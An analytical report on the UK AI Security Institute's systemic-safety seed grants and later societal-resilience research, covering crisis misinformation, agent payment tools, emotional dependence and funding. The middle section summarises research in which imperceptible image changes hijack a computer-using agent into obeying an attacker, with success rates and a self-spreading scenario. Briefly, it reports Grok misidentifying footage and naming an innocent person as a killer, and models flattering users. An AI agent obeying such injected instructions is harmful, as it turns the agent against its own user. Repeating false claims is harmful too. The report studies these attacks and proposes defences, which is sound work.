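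Time probably limited projects as much as money did. A team that needed three months to hire a researcher, and two more to get permission to use patient records, would have had seven months left for the research and no right to an extension. Teams that already had staff and data had a clear advantage, which fits poorly with the aim of finding groups the institute did not know.

A longer grant has its own problem, because the technology changes during the work. At the pace the institute measured, the length of cyber task a model can complete grows roughly fivefold over a 12-month grant. Measurements of one model's errors could be out of date before the final report. Findings about the institution using the model last longer, since a hospital ward without a paper backup is vulnerable whichever model it uses.

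The institute could have spent the same £4 million on two projects of £2 million each. If every project had a 10% chance of finding a direction worth pursuing, 20 projects would give an 88% chance of at least one success, and two projects only 19%. A larger grant pays for more time, staff and access to data, so its chance should be higher, but each of the two projects would need about a 65% chance to match the 20 small ones. Few funders could be that confident about a field this new. Larger grants make more sense once a promising direction exists, because a question such as how many hospitals could cope without AI needs one large sample, which 20 separate pilot studies with different methods would not provide.

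## What the 20 grants paid for

The AI Security Institute's grants page gives the total of 20 grants but no titles or lead organisations. At least two of the 20 teams have credited the grants in their publications. A team at the Alan Turing Institute studied how AI adds to false information after terrorist attacks, riots and other crises. Researchers at the University of Oxford, one of whom probably held a grant, showed how an attacker could take over an AI agent that operates somebody's computer. Two projects are too few to judge the programme by, but they differ enough to test how its definition worked in practice.

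Neither project is about financial markets, healthcare or energy grids, the examples the institute uses on the same page to explain why the programme exists. Some of the other 18 probably are, since the call asked for work on all three.

| | Alan Turing Institute | University of Oxford |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The information people rely on in a crisis | Settings where AI agents act for users |
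| Question | How does AI make false information worse after a crisis, and what should government do? | Can an image on a screen turn an agent against its user? |
| Method | Literature review, 25 interviews and a simulated incident | Attacks on an agent in a simulated Windows computer |
| Link to the programme | Stated by the researcher | Probable |

### How certain the links are

Direct evidence for the Turing project comes from *Meta Oversight Board* (Stockwell, 2025), a submission to the panel that reviews Meta's decisions about online content. The submission described a project under the grants programme and promised a report in early 2026. Sam Stockwell works at the Turing's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which published a report on the same subject in February 2026, about a year after the grants were due to start. The Turing was one of the programme's two partners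 in May 2024 but was missing from the October list, which probably left it free to compete for a grant.

The Oxford link has to be inferred from the grant's name. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) lists a "UK AISI Fast Grant" as funding for one co-author. AISI is the institute's abbreviation, and the UK government called the programme "fast grants" in May 2024, so this is very likely the same scheme. But the paper first appeared in March 2025, weeks after the planned start date, so most of the experiments must have come earlier. The paper is therefore better evidence of the kind of researcher the institute funded than of the work the grant paid for.

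*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) examines the use of frontier AI in critical infrastructure. Its grant title includes the words "Building Societal Resilience", but its acknowledgements credit the Challenge Fund, which the institute opened in March 2025 as a separate scheme from the Systemic AI Safety Grants.

### False information after a crisis

In July 2024 an attacker murdered three girls in the English town of Southport. The public had no reliable information about the suspect, and rumours spread that he was a Muslim immigrant. Extremist groups used the rumours to organise anti-Muslim protests, and in the days of rioting that followed, rioters attacked migrant communities and injured police officers. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) quotes a parliamentary inquiry's finding that the absence of facts "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow". The societal system at risk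 is the supply of information in the first hours after a shock, when police, journalists and residents have to act on very little.

The CETaS researchers reviewed existing studies, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and academia, and simulated a security incident involving AI (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). Their report, *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, counts at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI helped spread false or inflammatory material (Poland Insight, *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*).

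These methods suit a first study of a new problem. Interviews can reveal which procedures officials lack, and a simulation lets researchers watch a threat develop without waiting for the next attack. But the 15 crises are on the list because they involved AI, so the list cannot show how many crises passed without AI-generated content, or whether AI made the outcome worse. To learn that, researchers would need to start from a list of all major crises and compare those with and without such content.

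Stockwell's article describes who makes the content, which sites and accounts spread it, and how chatbots repeat it. During the Southport riots, people circulated AI-generated songs urging listeners to "hunt down" groups they associated with the killer. Stockwell's submission cites an analysis in which violent, xenophobic AI-generated material was three times as likely as non-synthetic content to be viewed. After the December 2025 terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia, a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda shared a fake image that appeared to show a survivor staging his injuries. The image received more than 10 million views and fed a conspiracy theory that Israeli intelligence had organised the attack.

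Governments also used these tools. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, posted an AI-generated image of missile strikes that drew over 6 million views. Israel's foreign minister posted an AI-generated video in which a strike on Tehran's Evin prison blew open the gates. The real attack did far more damage and killed civilians. Relying on official sources to correct false information is therefore harder in a war, because those sources may be spreading it.

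People can cause some of the harm without intending to deceive. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the FBI released blurry pictures of a person it wanted to identify. Internet users sharpened them with AI tools, which invented the missing detail and in some versions changed the shape of the face and the shirt. Anyone using such a picture to search for the suspect could have accused the wrong person.

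The evidence suggests that false stories spread mainly because there is money in them. Channel3Now, the website that first published a false name for the Southport suspect, came from a service that advertises AI content to people seeking "passive income". The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* quotes the CETaS report's conclusion that AI-generated misinformation, funded by online advertising and with little human editing, "played a role" in the falsehoods that followed. The article also gives an estimate of 2,089 AI-generated "news" sites in 16 languages. After a driver rammed his car into crowds at Liverpool football club's victory parade in May 2025, 40% of the speculation that he was an immigrant or asylum seeker came from inauthentic accounts, apparently run to earn money from the attention.

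These findings support only a limited claim about AI. AI probably helped write Channel3Now's articles, given how the outlet was set up, but this does not prove that a model invented the false name. Poland Insight reports that recommendation algorithms and influential politicians also helped the Southport rumours spread. In Liverpool, 60% of the speculation came from accounts that were not identified as fake, so deleting the accounts identified as fake would have left most of it online.

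At the last stage, people ask chatbots what has happened. A model has no training data about an event that began an hour ago, so it searches the web and may repeat whatever is popular there. Most of Stockwell's examples involve Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, Grok described old footage from an airport in Sudan as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. It also named an innocent person as Kirk's killer.

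Grok also made the opposite mistake. The Independent reports that it accepted a fake image of the Bondi attack as authentic but dismissed a genuine Metropolitan Police video of a protest as fake, a claim that received two million views. Teaching users to be more suspicious would therefore solve only part of the problem, since someone who distrusted every image and video would have avoided the first error but made the second. The institute raised this balance between too much and too little reliance in its call.

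It is still unclear how much difference AI made overall. Stockwell told the news agency Newseria, in remarks carried by Poland Insight, that AI tools produced only about 4–5% of the disinformation in the European elections, and that there was no evidence AI had directly influenced an election result. Crises could be different, since they leave less time for corrections and there are fewer established facts to check against. But the election figure is a good reason not to assume that AI is responsible for most false information after an attack. Most of the AI content in the Israel–Iran conflict exaggerated one side's military strength, as wartime propaganda did long before AI.

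### What the Turing team recommended

The CETaS researchers' main recommendation is a government crisis plan specifically for AI. It would set out which signs to monitor, how serious a threat must become before officials escalate it, and how officials and AI companies would share data. The researchers also want chatbots to warn users that their answers are unreliable while an incident is unfolding. They ask Ofcom, the communications regulator, to examine the income from AI-generated falsehoods as part of a consultation on fraudulent advertising. They also want AI developers to exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

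The thresholds would be hard to set. If officials had acted only on content with over 5 million views, they would have picked up the Bondi image and Khamenei's post but missed Grok's claim about the police video. They would also have missed a post with a few thousand views that gave a mosque's address or named an innocent man as a killer. A useful threshold would have to depend on what the content might lead people to do as well as how many have seen it. The plan would also need to specify who decides, because officials who label a claim false in the first hour may turn out to be wrong.

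Action on advertising looks more promising for cases like Channel3Now, because it removes the reason for running such a site and doesn't require proof that AI wrote a particular article. It would do much less about the Pravda network or a government at war, since neither depends on advertising income. Chatbot warnings are inexpensive and could be introduced quickly, but people often dismiss pop-ups without reading them. A stronger version would have the chatbot decline to name suspects until the police had done so.

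Stockwell acknowledges in his submission that more research is needed on how well different responses work, and most of his evidence comes from outside the project. In Taiwan, users of the messaging app LINE can send links to a chatbot that compares them with claims fact-checkers have already examined. The chatbot handled more than 230,000 submissions during the COVID-19 pandemic. That shows demand for the service, but not whether people changed their minds or stopped sharing false stories.

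There is better evidence for DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories. In a study of about 2,000 people who believed at least one such theory, talking to it reduced their confidence in the theory by about 20% on average. Stockwell reports that some of the reductions lasted two months. But DebunkBot draws on a large store of knowledge about each theory, and in the hours after the Southport murders the public lacked the facts needed for a rebuttal. The researchers recognise this gap and plan to study how AI could help with debunking during a crisis.

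Another tool, the Social Media Analytics and Reporting Tool (SMART), uses AI to classify posts. It showed how quickly false claims about Southport had spread and where in the country they were concentrated. Stockwell suggested to Newseria that this could help direct accurate messages to the areas at greatest risk. But the analysis came after the event, so it doesn't show whether police or councils could get a reliable map early enough to prevent violence.

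### Taking over an AI agent

The Oxford paper, which also has an author from Johannes Kepler University in Linz, is about agents that interpret screenshots and operate a computer's mouse and keyboard. An attacker who tricks such an agent can make it send files or change settings, not just produce harmful text as a chatbot might. Aichberger and colleagues found that small changes to an image, hard for a person to notice, could make an agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

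They ran their tests in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment with 154 tasks of 12 kinds. The agent used Llama 3.2, a family of models whose weights Meta has published. The researchers put altered images in a desktop background and a social media post, and tried to provoke two harmful actions, filling up the computer's memory and opening a pornographic website. For the broader tests, they prepared the images with one set of 12 tasks and 12 screens, then tested them on a different set.

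| Test | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Image made for one task and one screen, tested on both | 100% |
| The same image with a different task | 31–100% |
| The same image on a different screen | 0% |
| Image made for many tasks and screens, tested on new ones | 75–100% |
| The same image with different screen-reading software | 24–98% |
| The same image on a new screen, met partway through a longer task | 38–67% |

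The ranges cover both harmful actions and different settings for how random the model's output is. Where a row covers both locations, so does its range. The simplest attack failed completely on a different screen. The broader one still worked in many cases after the researchers replaced the software that reads the screen. An image prepared for three Llama models together succeeded at least 92% of the time on those three but did not transfer effectively to a fourth.

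That last result is an important limit on the attack, because the attacker has to know which model the agent uses and have access to its weights, which the developers of most leading commercial models keep private. The agent also has to come across the image. The tests made this easier by assuming that the altered post came first in the feed and that no icons covered the image on the desktop. But the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the agent reproduced the attacker's instructions exactly, so the figures omit attacks that merely disrupted the user's task. Llama 3.2 dates from 2024, so these percentages are not estimates for the agents people use in 2026.

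Aichberger and colleagues argue that even attacks that rarely succeed would matter if agents became as popular as chatbots. With 300 million users, an attack that worked on one in a million would compromise 300 computers. The warning about scale is fair, but 300 compromised home computers would not threaten a society, while 300 in the control rooms of water companies might. The paper does not study where agents are in use.

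Its most systemic idea is that an image could spread by itself if it made each agent share the post that contained it. The researchers raise this possibility without testing it. A simple formula shows what such a test would need to measure:

R = c × m × s

In the formula R = c × m × s, R is the average number of other agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise, c is the number of other agents that see each shared post, m is the share of those that run a vulnerable model, and s is the attack's success rate. As an invented example, if 50 agents see each post, 10% of them run a vulnerable model and the attack succeeds 40% of the time, R is 2 and the attack keeps growing. If only 4% ran a vulnerable model, R would be 0.8 and the attack would die out. The Oxford experiments measure s. The values of c and m depend on how people use agents and how many rely on the same model, and a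 study of society's exposure would have to start with those two values.

The paper suggests two main defences. A separate checker could compare the user's request with the agent's next action before allowing it. Because the checker would never see the screen, an image could not mislead it. The agent could also check its own plans against the task and look for anything out of place. For example, if a user asked for a summary of the latest posts, either check should catch an attempt to open an unrelated website.

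The paper proposes these defences but does not test them. They would probably work best for narrow requests. A broad one such as "sort out my inbox" could justify deleting messages, forwarding them or opening attachments, so it would be hard for a checker that can't see the screen to recognise a harmful action. If the checker asked the user for approval each time, the agent would be much less useful, and people might start approving everything. A proper trial would therefore count the legitimate tasks a checker blocks as well as the attacks it stops.

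### How the definition held in practice

The Turing project clearly studies a societal system, namely how a country stays informed during an emergency. Most of its recommendations are for a government, a regulator and the companies that run online services. It also closely follows an example the institute itself gave, misinformation. The warnings in chatbots are the only borderline measure, because they change the AI product, though not the model itself.

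It fits less well with the programme's focus on frontier AI. Image sharpeners, networks of fake accounts and services that fill websites with articles do not need the most capable models. The call also set a two-to-five-year horizon, but all 15 crises had happened by the end of 2025. A looser reading of the programme's scope was sensible in this case, because a strict limit to frontier models would have excluded much of what went wrong after Southport without making the research more useful.

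The Oxford paper mainly studies an AI system. The weakness is in the agent, the experiments run on a simulated computer, and the design includes no institution. Hendrycks and his co-authors would have classed the work as robustness, not systemic safety. Retraining the model to resist such images would have been outside the scope of the UK call. The checker fits the call better, because it works outside the model and the call included a request for ways to monitor agents in real time.

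One explanation is that "system" can also mean the whole AI product. The agent in the Oxford tests combines a model with a screen reader and tools for controlling the computer, and the attack's success depended partly on which screen reader the agent used. Testing the model alone would have missed that. A researcher could reasonably call this a study of a system, although the AI Security Institute had defined the field in October 2024 by the "broader societal risks" of deployment.

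The institute's aims also widened. Before the awards, it asked in its *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) for methods, tools and knowledge to help "adapt and safeguard societal systems". Once the projects were under way, the AI Security Institute listed among the programme's objectives methods to "ensure AI systems operate safely and predictably at scale". The Oxford paper fits that objective easily. The Turing project fits better under another listed objective, investigating how AI interacts with its social, economic and technical environment. The institute may have broadened the description to match the projects it had chosen, or it may never have meant to separate work on models strictly from work on society.

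The paper is only weak evidence that the institute ignored its own rule, because a grant proposal can differ a lot from what its author has just published. The Oxford researcher may have proposed to study how organisations could use agents safely, with the attack as a starting point. That proposal would have fit well within the call, and the researcher's expertise in how agents fail would have been a good reason to fund it. The 20 proposals would show how often the institute paid for work on AI systems themselves, and whether applicants had to explain what their results would change for a hospital, a bank or a power company.

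## What followed the first phase

The institute meant its seed grants to lead to larger ones. In October 2024 the UK government promised to release the rest of the £8.5 million in further phases. No public record shows that a second phase opened, or what became of the remaining £4.5 million. The institute started other funds, with different subjects and rules, and in 2025 it formed its own team to study societal resilience.

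### The second phase

Applicants never learned much about the second phase. The programme's FAQ said that more information on how to get second-phase funding would follow "at a later date". The institute meant the results of the first phase to guide the second, and the seed grants were due to end in February 2026, so a second phase could hardly have opened before that spring.

By December 2026 there was no sign of a further round. AISI's *Grants* page had mentioned none in 2025. When Bengio and colleagues listed recent spending on resilience in February 2026, they attributed only the first phase, worth up to £4 million, to the institute. That list is weak evidence on its own, because it also leaves out the Challenge Fund, which the institute opened in March 2025.

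The £4.5 million may have gone into the Challenge Fund. The amounts are similar, and the fund opened four weeks after the seed grants were due to start. But ministers presented the fund as new, and neither their announcement nor the grants page connects it with the second phase. The money could equally have gone to other work at the institute or back to the Treasury. In any case, teams that had used their seed grants to show that an idea worked had no dedicated larger grant to apply for.

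### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025 with £5 million, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Feryal Clark, then a minister for AI, justified it as a way to build trust and remove barriers to adoption, much as Kyle had justified the seed grants. Each grant was worth between £50,000 and £200,000, so the fund could pay for between 25 and 100 projects, depending on their size.

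*AISI Challenge Fund*, a My Research Connect listing for researchers, gives the fund's four areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Safeguards are measures to stop people misusing a model. Control means limiting what an AI system can do even if it tries to escape oversight. Only societal resilience clearly continued the subject of the seed grants, since the other three areas mostly concern AI systems themselves. If the institute had divided the money equally, resilience would have received £1.25 million, enough for six full-sized grants. One resilience grant paid for *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, the study of critical infrastructure.

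The fund also differed from the seed grants in who could apply. Universities and non-profits anywhere in the world were eligible, but companies were not. The institute gained access to foreign expertise but lost applications from businesses, some of which hold the best records of how AI fails in daily use.

The institute's own staff played a larger part in selection. Applicants first sent an expression of interest. Those on the shortlist then worked with a "research sponsor" from the institute to improve the full application, usually over about two weeks, and could expect a decision within another four weeks. A sponsor can steer a project towards a question that officials need answered, but the arrangement probably also discourages proposals that challenge the institute's assumptions, which outside reviewers might have welcomed.

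AISI paid grant holders monthly in arrears, after they had reported on agreed milestones, and considered an advance only in exceptional cases. This protected public money, because the institute could stop paying stalled projects, but it also favoured organisations with savings. A charity with a year-long £120,000 project would have had to find about £10,000 for the first month's work before any grant money arrived, a sum a university could cover easily.

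The fund closed to applications on 1 August 2025, according to the government's procurement website, Contracts Finder (2025). By then, the seed grants had run for less than half of their 12 months, so their holders could have applied using early findings but not finished work. The limit of £200,000 was no higher than before.

### The Alignment Project

The larger grants came in a different field, alignment research, through the Alignment Project, which the institute and its partners launched in 2025. In its first round, it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, with up to £1 million for each. The average grant was therefore roughly £450,000, more than twice the maximum seed grant.

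| | Seed grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Protecting society and its infrastructure | Safeguards, control, alignment, societal resilience | Alignment |
| Total | £4 million | £5 million | Over £27 million |
| Each grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Up to £1 million |
| Projects | 20 | 25 if all were full-sized | Over 60 |
| Source of the money | UK government | UK government | Governments, companies and philanthropists |

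The 2024 call excluded alignment, which it described as model safety. The first round of the Alignment Project was worth nearly seven times as much as the seed grants. Other governments, companies and philanthropists contributed to it, and alignment experiments can need a lot of expensive computing, so the difference is not a reliable measure of British ministers' priorities. It does suggest that the institute found it easier to raise money for research on AI systems than for research on the societies that use them. Part of the reason may be that the benefits of resilience are so widely spread.

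In either case, the sums are small compared with private spending. Bengio and colleagues put private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion in 2024. They list other funds for resilience, including $2 million from Microsoft and OpenAI, which is smaller than the institute's fund, and $10 million from Anthropic for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is far larger, but it also covers other causes, and it supports only the technical side of resilience.

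### The first phase against its own criteria

The institute wanted the first phase to identify promising directions for larger grants. No larger grants are known to have followed, but that may reflect the institute's budget more than the research. A fairer test is whether the projects found anything worth a larger grant.

The Alan Turing Institute's project showed how hard it is to rebut rumours in the first hours after an attack. It also called for a crisis plan, but there is no evidence that this prompted the government's planning for incidents with AI agents, which concerns a different kind of crisis. The Oxford paper raises good questions for a larger study, but most of the work behind it probably came before the grant. The other 18 projects have no published account to judge them by.

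The seed grants are unlikely to have had a large influence on the institute's own research. The institute published its four priorities for societal resilience in July 2025, less than six months into the grants, and two of them had already appeared in the call. The people who wrote the call probably had more influence on those priorities than the applicants did.

The other criterion, a shared understanding of systemic AI safety, is harder to assess, partly because the institute stopped using the term. Its later team and funding area are called "societal resilience", as is part of the international research agenda. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (July 2026) lists societal resilience as one of four main research areas, alongside risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, and control. Its section on resilience begins with monitoring the AI ecosystem, followed by incident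 response, both of which the institute had asked for in its 2024 call. So researchers outside the programme now treat this as a field. It is impossible to tell how much the grants contributed, since the work on societal adaptation that the institute cited was older than the programme.

There is even less evidence about the grant holders. The two known projects use quite different ideas of a "system", and nobody has published a comparison of the teams' views at the start and the end.

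In the October 2024 blog post, the AI Security Institute also set three goals for the first phase: an initial understanding of risks in key sectors, a wider research community, and promising mitigations to promote later. The programme probably did most to widen the research community, because it paid 20 teams to work on the subject and required them to meet. Whether the teams stayed in the field after the funding ended is a better test of that goal than their attendance at meetings. The institute has the evidence for a fuller assessment, because its officers collected reports from every team.

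### A team inside the institute

While the seed grants were running, the institute began similar research with its own staff. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists societal resilience as one of six areas of risk and describes it as "a new research activity for 2025". The other five are cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could also help someone make weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, and human influence. The agenda starts from the premise that nobody had a clear picture of how organisations in critical sectors were using advanced AI, how fast use would grow, or how well British society would cope.

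AISI's new Societal Resilience team has to monitor the use of frontier AI and give the government risk assessments. Its first post, dated 3 July 2025, dealt with crime. Its second, *Navigating the uncharted*, dated 24 July, set out the team's general approach, including how it chooses its subjects. Current or near-term frontier AI must make the risk possible, the harm must be serious, and the team must have a realistic way to track and reduce it. These criteria led to four priorities.

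| Priority | The team's concern | Place in the 2024 call |
|---|---|---|
| Critical overreliance | Accidents or wide failures when energy grids, supply chains or telecoms depend on AI decisions | One of five main topics |
| Emotional dependence | Manipulation and unhealthy attachment, especially among young and vulnerable people | No topic or sector of its own |
| Fraud and crime | More convincing scams, on a larger scale and at greater speed | Indirect, through cyberattacks and synthetic media |
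| Financial instability | Crashes or shortages of liquidity caused by AI agents that react to one another | One of ten sectors |

Requiring that a risk be trackable is sensible for a small team, but it favours harms that produce data. For example, banks count frauds, and software registries list new tools for agents. If judges slowly lost the habit of checking evidence for themselves, no dataset would record it, although the damage could be just as serious.

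The team maps where people use AI, including uses that employers have not approved. It assesses who is vulnerable and how harm to individuals could grow into a wider crisis. It also builds indicators to track the risk over time and tests possible remedies. For companion apps, this could mean surveying who uses them, studying which users suffer when an app changes or disappears, repeating the survey regularly, and testing whether reminders to take a break help.

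Much of this comes from the original definition of systemic AI safety. The team still studies harm that arises from deployment, and it wants remedies that governments, regulators and communities, as well as AI companies, can use. But its scope is narrower. The call had covered risks two to five years away, while the team concentrates on what AI can do now or will soon be able to do. Education, healthcare, justice, the labour market and the information ecosystem were all prominent in the call, but are now subjects that the team wants to monitor "beyond" its priorities.

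The call's limits on studying the model itself, however, have loosened. The team's methods include "capability elicitation", or drawing out the most that a model can do, and its possible remedies include technical safeguards. A strict limit would have been awkward for research on emotional dependence. People become attached to companion apps partly because developers give them human-like features, so a researcher who could study only the users would have to ignore one of the most likely causes.

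### Emotional use of AI

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, includes survey data on one of the team's topics. Of 2,028 people in the UK, chosen to match the census, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

With a sample of that size, the 33% is accurate to within about two percentage points, as long as the participants answered honestly and were typical of the population. The report's summary slightly overstates the result as "over a third" of citizens. A more important limit is that the 33% covers very different behaviour, from asking a chatbot for advice after one bad day to talking to an AI companion every night. The 4% who use AI this way daily, about 80 people in the sample, are a better starting point for research on dependence, but daily use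 could also be harmless or helpful.

The institute looked for dependence more directly by studying how people reacted to outages of CharacterAI, a companion app that lets users talk to invented characters. It followed a Reddit forum for the app's users, which had about 2.5 million members and normally received about 33 posts an hour. During one outage on 10 June, the rate rose to roughly 1,000 an hour. Many users described anxiety, depression or restlessness, and some wrote that they were sleeping badly or neglecting responsibilities.

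Studying an outage is clever because it takes the app away from everyone at once, whether or not they wanted a break. But people complain online when any popular service fails, so part of the surge is unrelated to emotional attachment. A comparison with outages of a game or a music service would show how large that part is. The people who post are also the most affected, and 1,000 posts come from at most 0.04% of the members. The study is good evidence that some users suffer when they lose access, but it can't show how common that is.

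The institute also ran large randomised trials on the effects of this kind of use, though the Trends Report gives no results from them on emotional dependence. Such trials could help show whether companion apps make people lonelier or whether lonely people are drawn to them, a question the survey leaves open.

### Agents that can move money

In its work on financial instability, the institute has looked at the tools available to AI agents. An agent can send a payment only if someone has connected it to payment software. The most common standard for such connections is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers publish programs called MCP servers, which offer one or more tools to any compatible agent. Many of these servers are public, so researchers can count them.

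For the Trends Report, AISI searched 27,899 listings and found over 1,000 servers for finance. A language model sorted these into five levels of autonomy according to what they let an agent do, and people checked its work. The share of new servers in the top two levels, which let an agent carry out transactions itself, grew between December 2024 and July 2025, most sharply in the last month. The data show only that developers offered more tools for transferring assets, though AISI concludes in the report's summary that people are increasingly entrusting agents with activities such as asset transfers. AISI did not check whether the tools worked as described.

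In March 2026, Merlin Stein, who works at the institute and at Oxford, released a larger study, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). He collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 and added download figures for about a quarter of them. He divided the tools into three kinds: those that let an agent read data, those that help it analyse data, and those that let it change something, such as by editing a file or sending money. The last kind, which he calls action tools, grew from 27% to 65% of downloads. AISI's summary, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting figure as 24%, a difference too small to affect the trend.

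Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Stein estimated the stakes of each tool's use by linking the tool to an occupation and using an American database that rates, from 0 to 100, how much the decisions in that occupation matter. Most action tools supported work of medium importance, such as administering computer systems, but finance had more high-stakes tools than expected from the general pattern. The score applies to the whole occupation, so it cannot distinguish an agent that pays for a train ticket from one that moves a company's reserves.

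Servers able to make payments increased from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later, about 26 times as many. Many of them handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse. Over roughly the same year, the number of tools of every kind rose from about 5,000 to 177,000, about 35 times as many. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since a server can contain several tools, but they suggest that payments grew along with the rest of the agent economy without taking a larger share of it. The rise still matters to banks, which have to deal with the number of agents that can pay, whatever their share.

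Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because Stein could not see whether anyone ran a tool after downloading it, and automated systems may download the same program many times. The data omit companies' private tools, which are probably the ones that large banks use. Stein also cautioned that the dangers of many agents acting at once, such as a bank run caused by simultaneous withdrawals, were still mostly theoretical. The incidents that Narayan reported from the summer of 2026 involved a different problem, in which agents acted against their operators' intentions.

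The method's main advantage is early warning. A volunteer published a tool for connecting agents to Google Calendar in December 2024. Anthropic added the same function to its chatbot the following April, and OpenAI did so in August. If payment tools spread the same way, a regulator that monitors public software could have several months to prepare before millions of customers can use them. The institute tried this monitoring in a project with the Bank of England, which is the clearest case of the team's research reaching an organisation that could act on it.

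### Crime and overreliance

Published evidence on the other two priorities is harder to find. On crime, the agenda describes a test by a different part of the institute, the criminal misuse programme. Working with partners in government, the institute wrote requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money without alerting auditors, and reworded them many times. A language model then graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. AISI acknowledges that the test covered only text and single questions. A criminal would normally ask follow-up questions.

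Even a perfect version of this test would measure the model's willingness to help, which is a matter of model safety. The resilience team has to find out how much more crime the model causes. A model might answer every question about embezzlement and cause no extra thefts, because the same advice is in books. The institute planned a much better test, which would give one group of people an AI model and another group only internet search, and compare how well they complete the task.

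Critical overreliance is first on the team's list, but the Trends Report has no measurements of it. The report's section on critical infrastructure deals with finance, and counting tools for agents does not show whether staff could run a power grid without them. Some of the work has moved outside the institute, including the Challenge Fund study of AI in infrastructure. In May 2026 AISI also announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience. Microsoft can see how organisations use its products, which few researchers can do. It also sells those products, so the value of the partnership will depend on whether the institute can publish findings unfavourable to the company.

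In April 2026 the institute's human influence researchers reported that the wording of a user's message affects how much a model flatters or agrees with the user, a finding relevant to overreliance. People could change their wording without any change to the model, so the finding fits the original idea of systemic safety well. Rewording is one of the few tested remedies in the institute's recent social research, most of which maps and measures problems.

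### Resilience in the international report

The February 2026 international report by Bengio and colleagues uses a broader idea of resilience than the institute's team does. It includes defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks, which the institute assigns to other teams. In this respect it is closer to the 2024 call, which welcomed proposals on DNA screening and power grids. The report also covers the labour market in more detail, where resistance might mean watching for occupations at risk, absorption might mean unemployment insurance, and recovery might mean retraining.

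The two agree more closely on method. Bengio and colleagues recommend a repeating cycle of forecasting, small trials, evaluation, and measurement after a remedy is in use, which resembles the team's four steps. They also say evidence is lacking on which risks are most likely and which remedies work. The institute's surveys and tool counts help with the first gap, but its published work has done much less to fill the second. The seed grants, which could fund tests of interventions, were one of the few British sources of money for research on that second gap.

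The report also warns that defensive tools, such as Google's Big Sleep agent for finding flaws in software, can help attackers too. A funder therefore has to consider who will be able to use a tool first, which may change as models spread.

The report is not fully independent confirmation of the institute's approach, because the institute provides part of the secretariat that organises it. But the writing team had full control of the content, and it judged most resilience measures to be untested, which is hardly favourable to the institute's programme.

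### The new name and social harms

When the institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025, some critics concluded that it was abandoning social questions. Rost (2026) makes this charge in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which compares six ways of governing AI. He writes that the institute excluded bias, discrimination and broader societal harms from its scope, and that the change of name removed the concerns of civil society. He rates the institute's legitimacy as "strained" partly for this reason. Rost notes that the ratings are one person's judgements.

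The claim about broader societal harms is hard to reconcile with what the institute did next. Its agenda for 2025 made societal resilience a new area of research and listed overreliance, job losses and the mass spread of AI-generated content among the risks to model. The team's priorities include the emotional effects of chatbots on young people.

The institute has also continued to study politics, which suggests that its concerns extend beyond hacking and weapons. Its Trends Report describes a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, in which 32% of chatbot users said they had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. That was equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. In experiments, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned almost exactly as much as people who searched the internet.

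Rost has a stronger case on bias and discrimination. Neither appears among the agenda's six areas of risk or the team's four priorities. This is odd, because the agenda's stated focus is on sectors where people meet AI "in ways that they cannot necessarily control or consent to". The false accusations in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal fit that description well, but none of the agenda's listed risks would clearly cover them. The nearest is harm to health or security from unreliable outputs, but a system can be reliable on average and still treat one group unfairly.

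The new name may not have caused this narrowing, since the international report narrowed in the same way between its first and second editions without changing its title. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and the 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on frontier AI risks. Both bodies seem to have decided that their expertise in the most capable models was most useful for studying those risks, and that others could study harms that older and simpler systems also cause. This division of labour is reasonable if others have the money and access to study those harms.

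Rost's other complaint is that people affected by AI have few ways to challenge the institute's choices. The seed grants gave civil society groups a limited way to do so, by proposing problems that the institute had missed, and the Challenge Fund did the same for non-profits until August 2025. Under the agenda, by contrast, changes to the list of research topics depend mainly on experts and government priorities, and the institute keeps part of its research plans secret for security reasons. But the institute had this weakness before it was renamed, since ministers created it without legislation in 2023 and have always been able to change its subjects without asking Parliament or the public.
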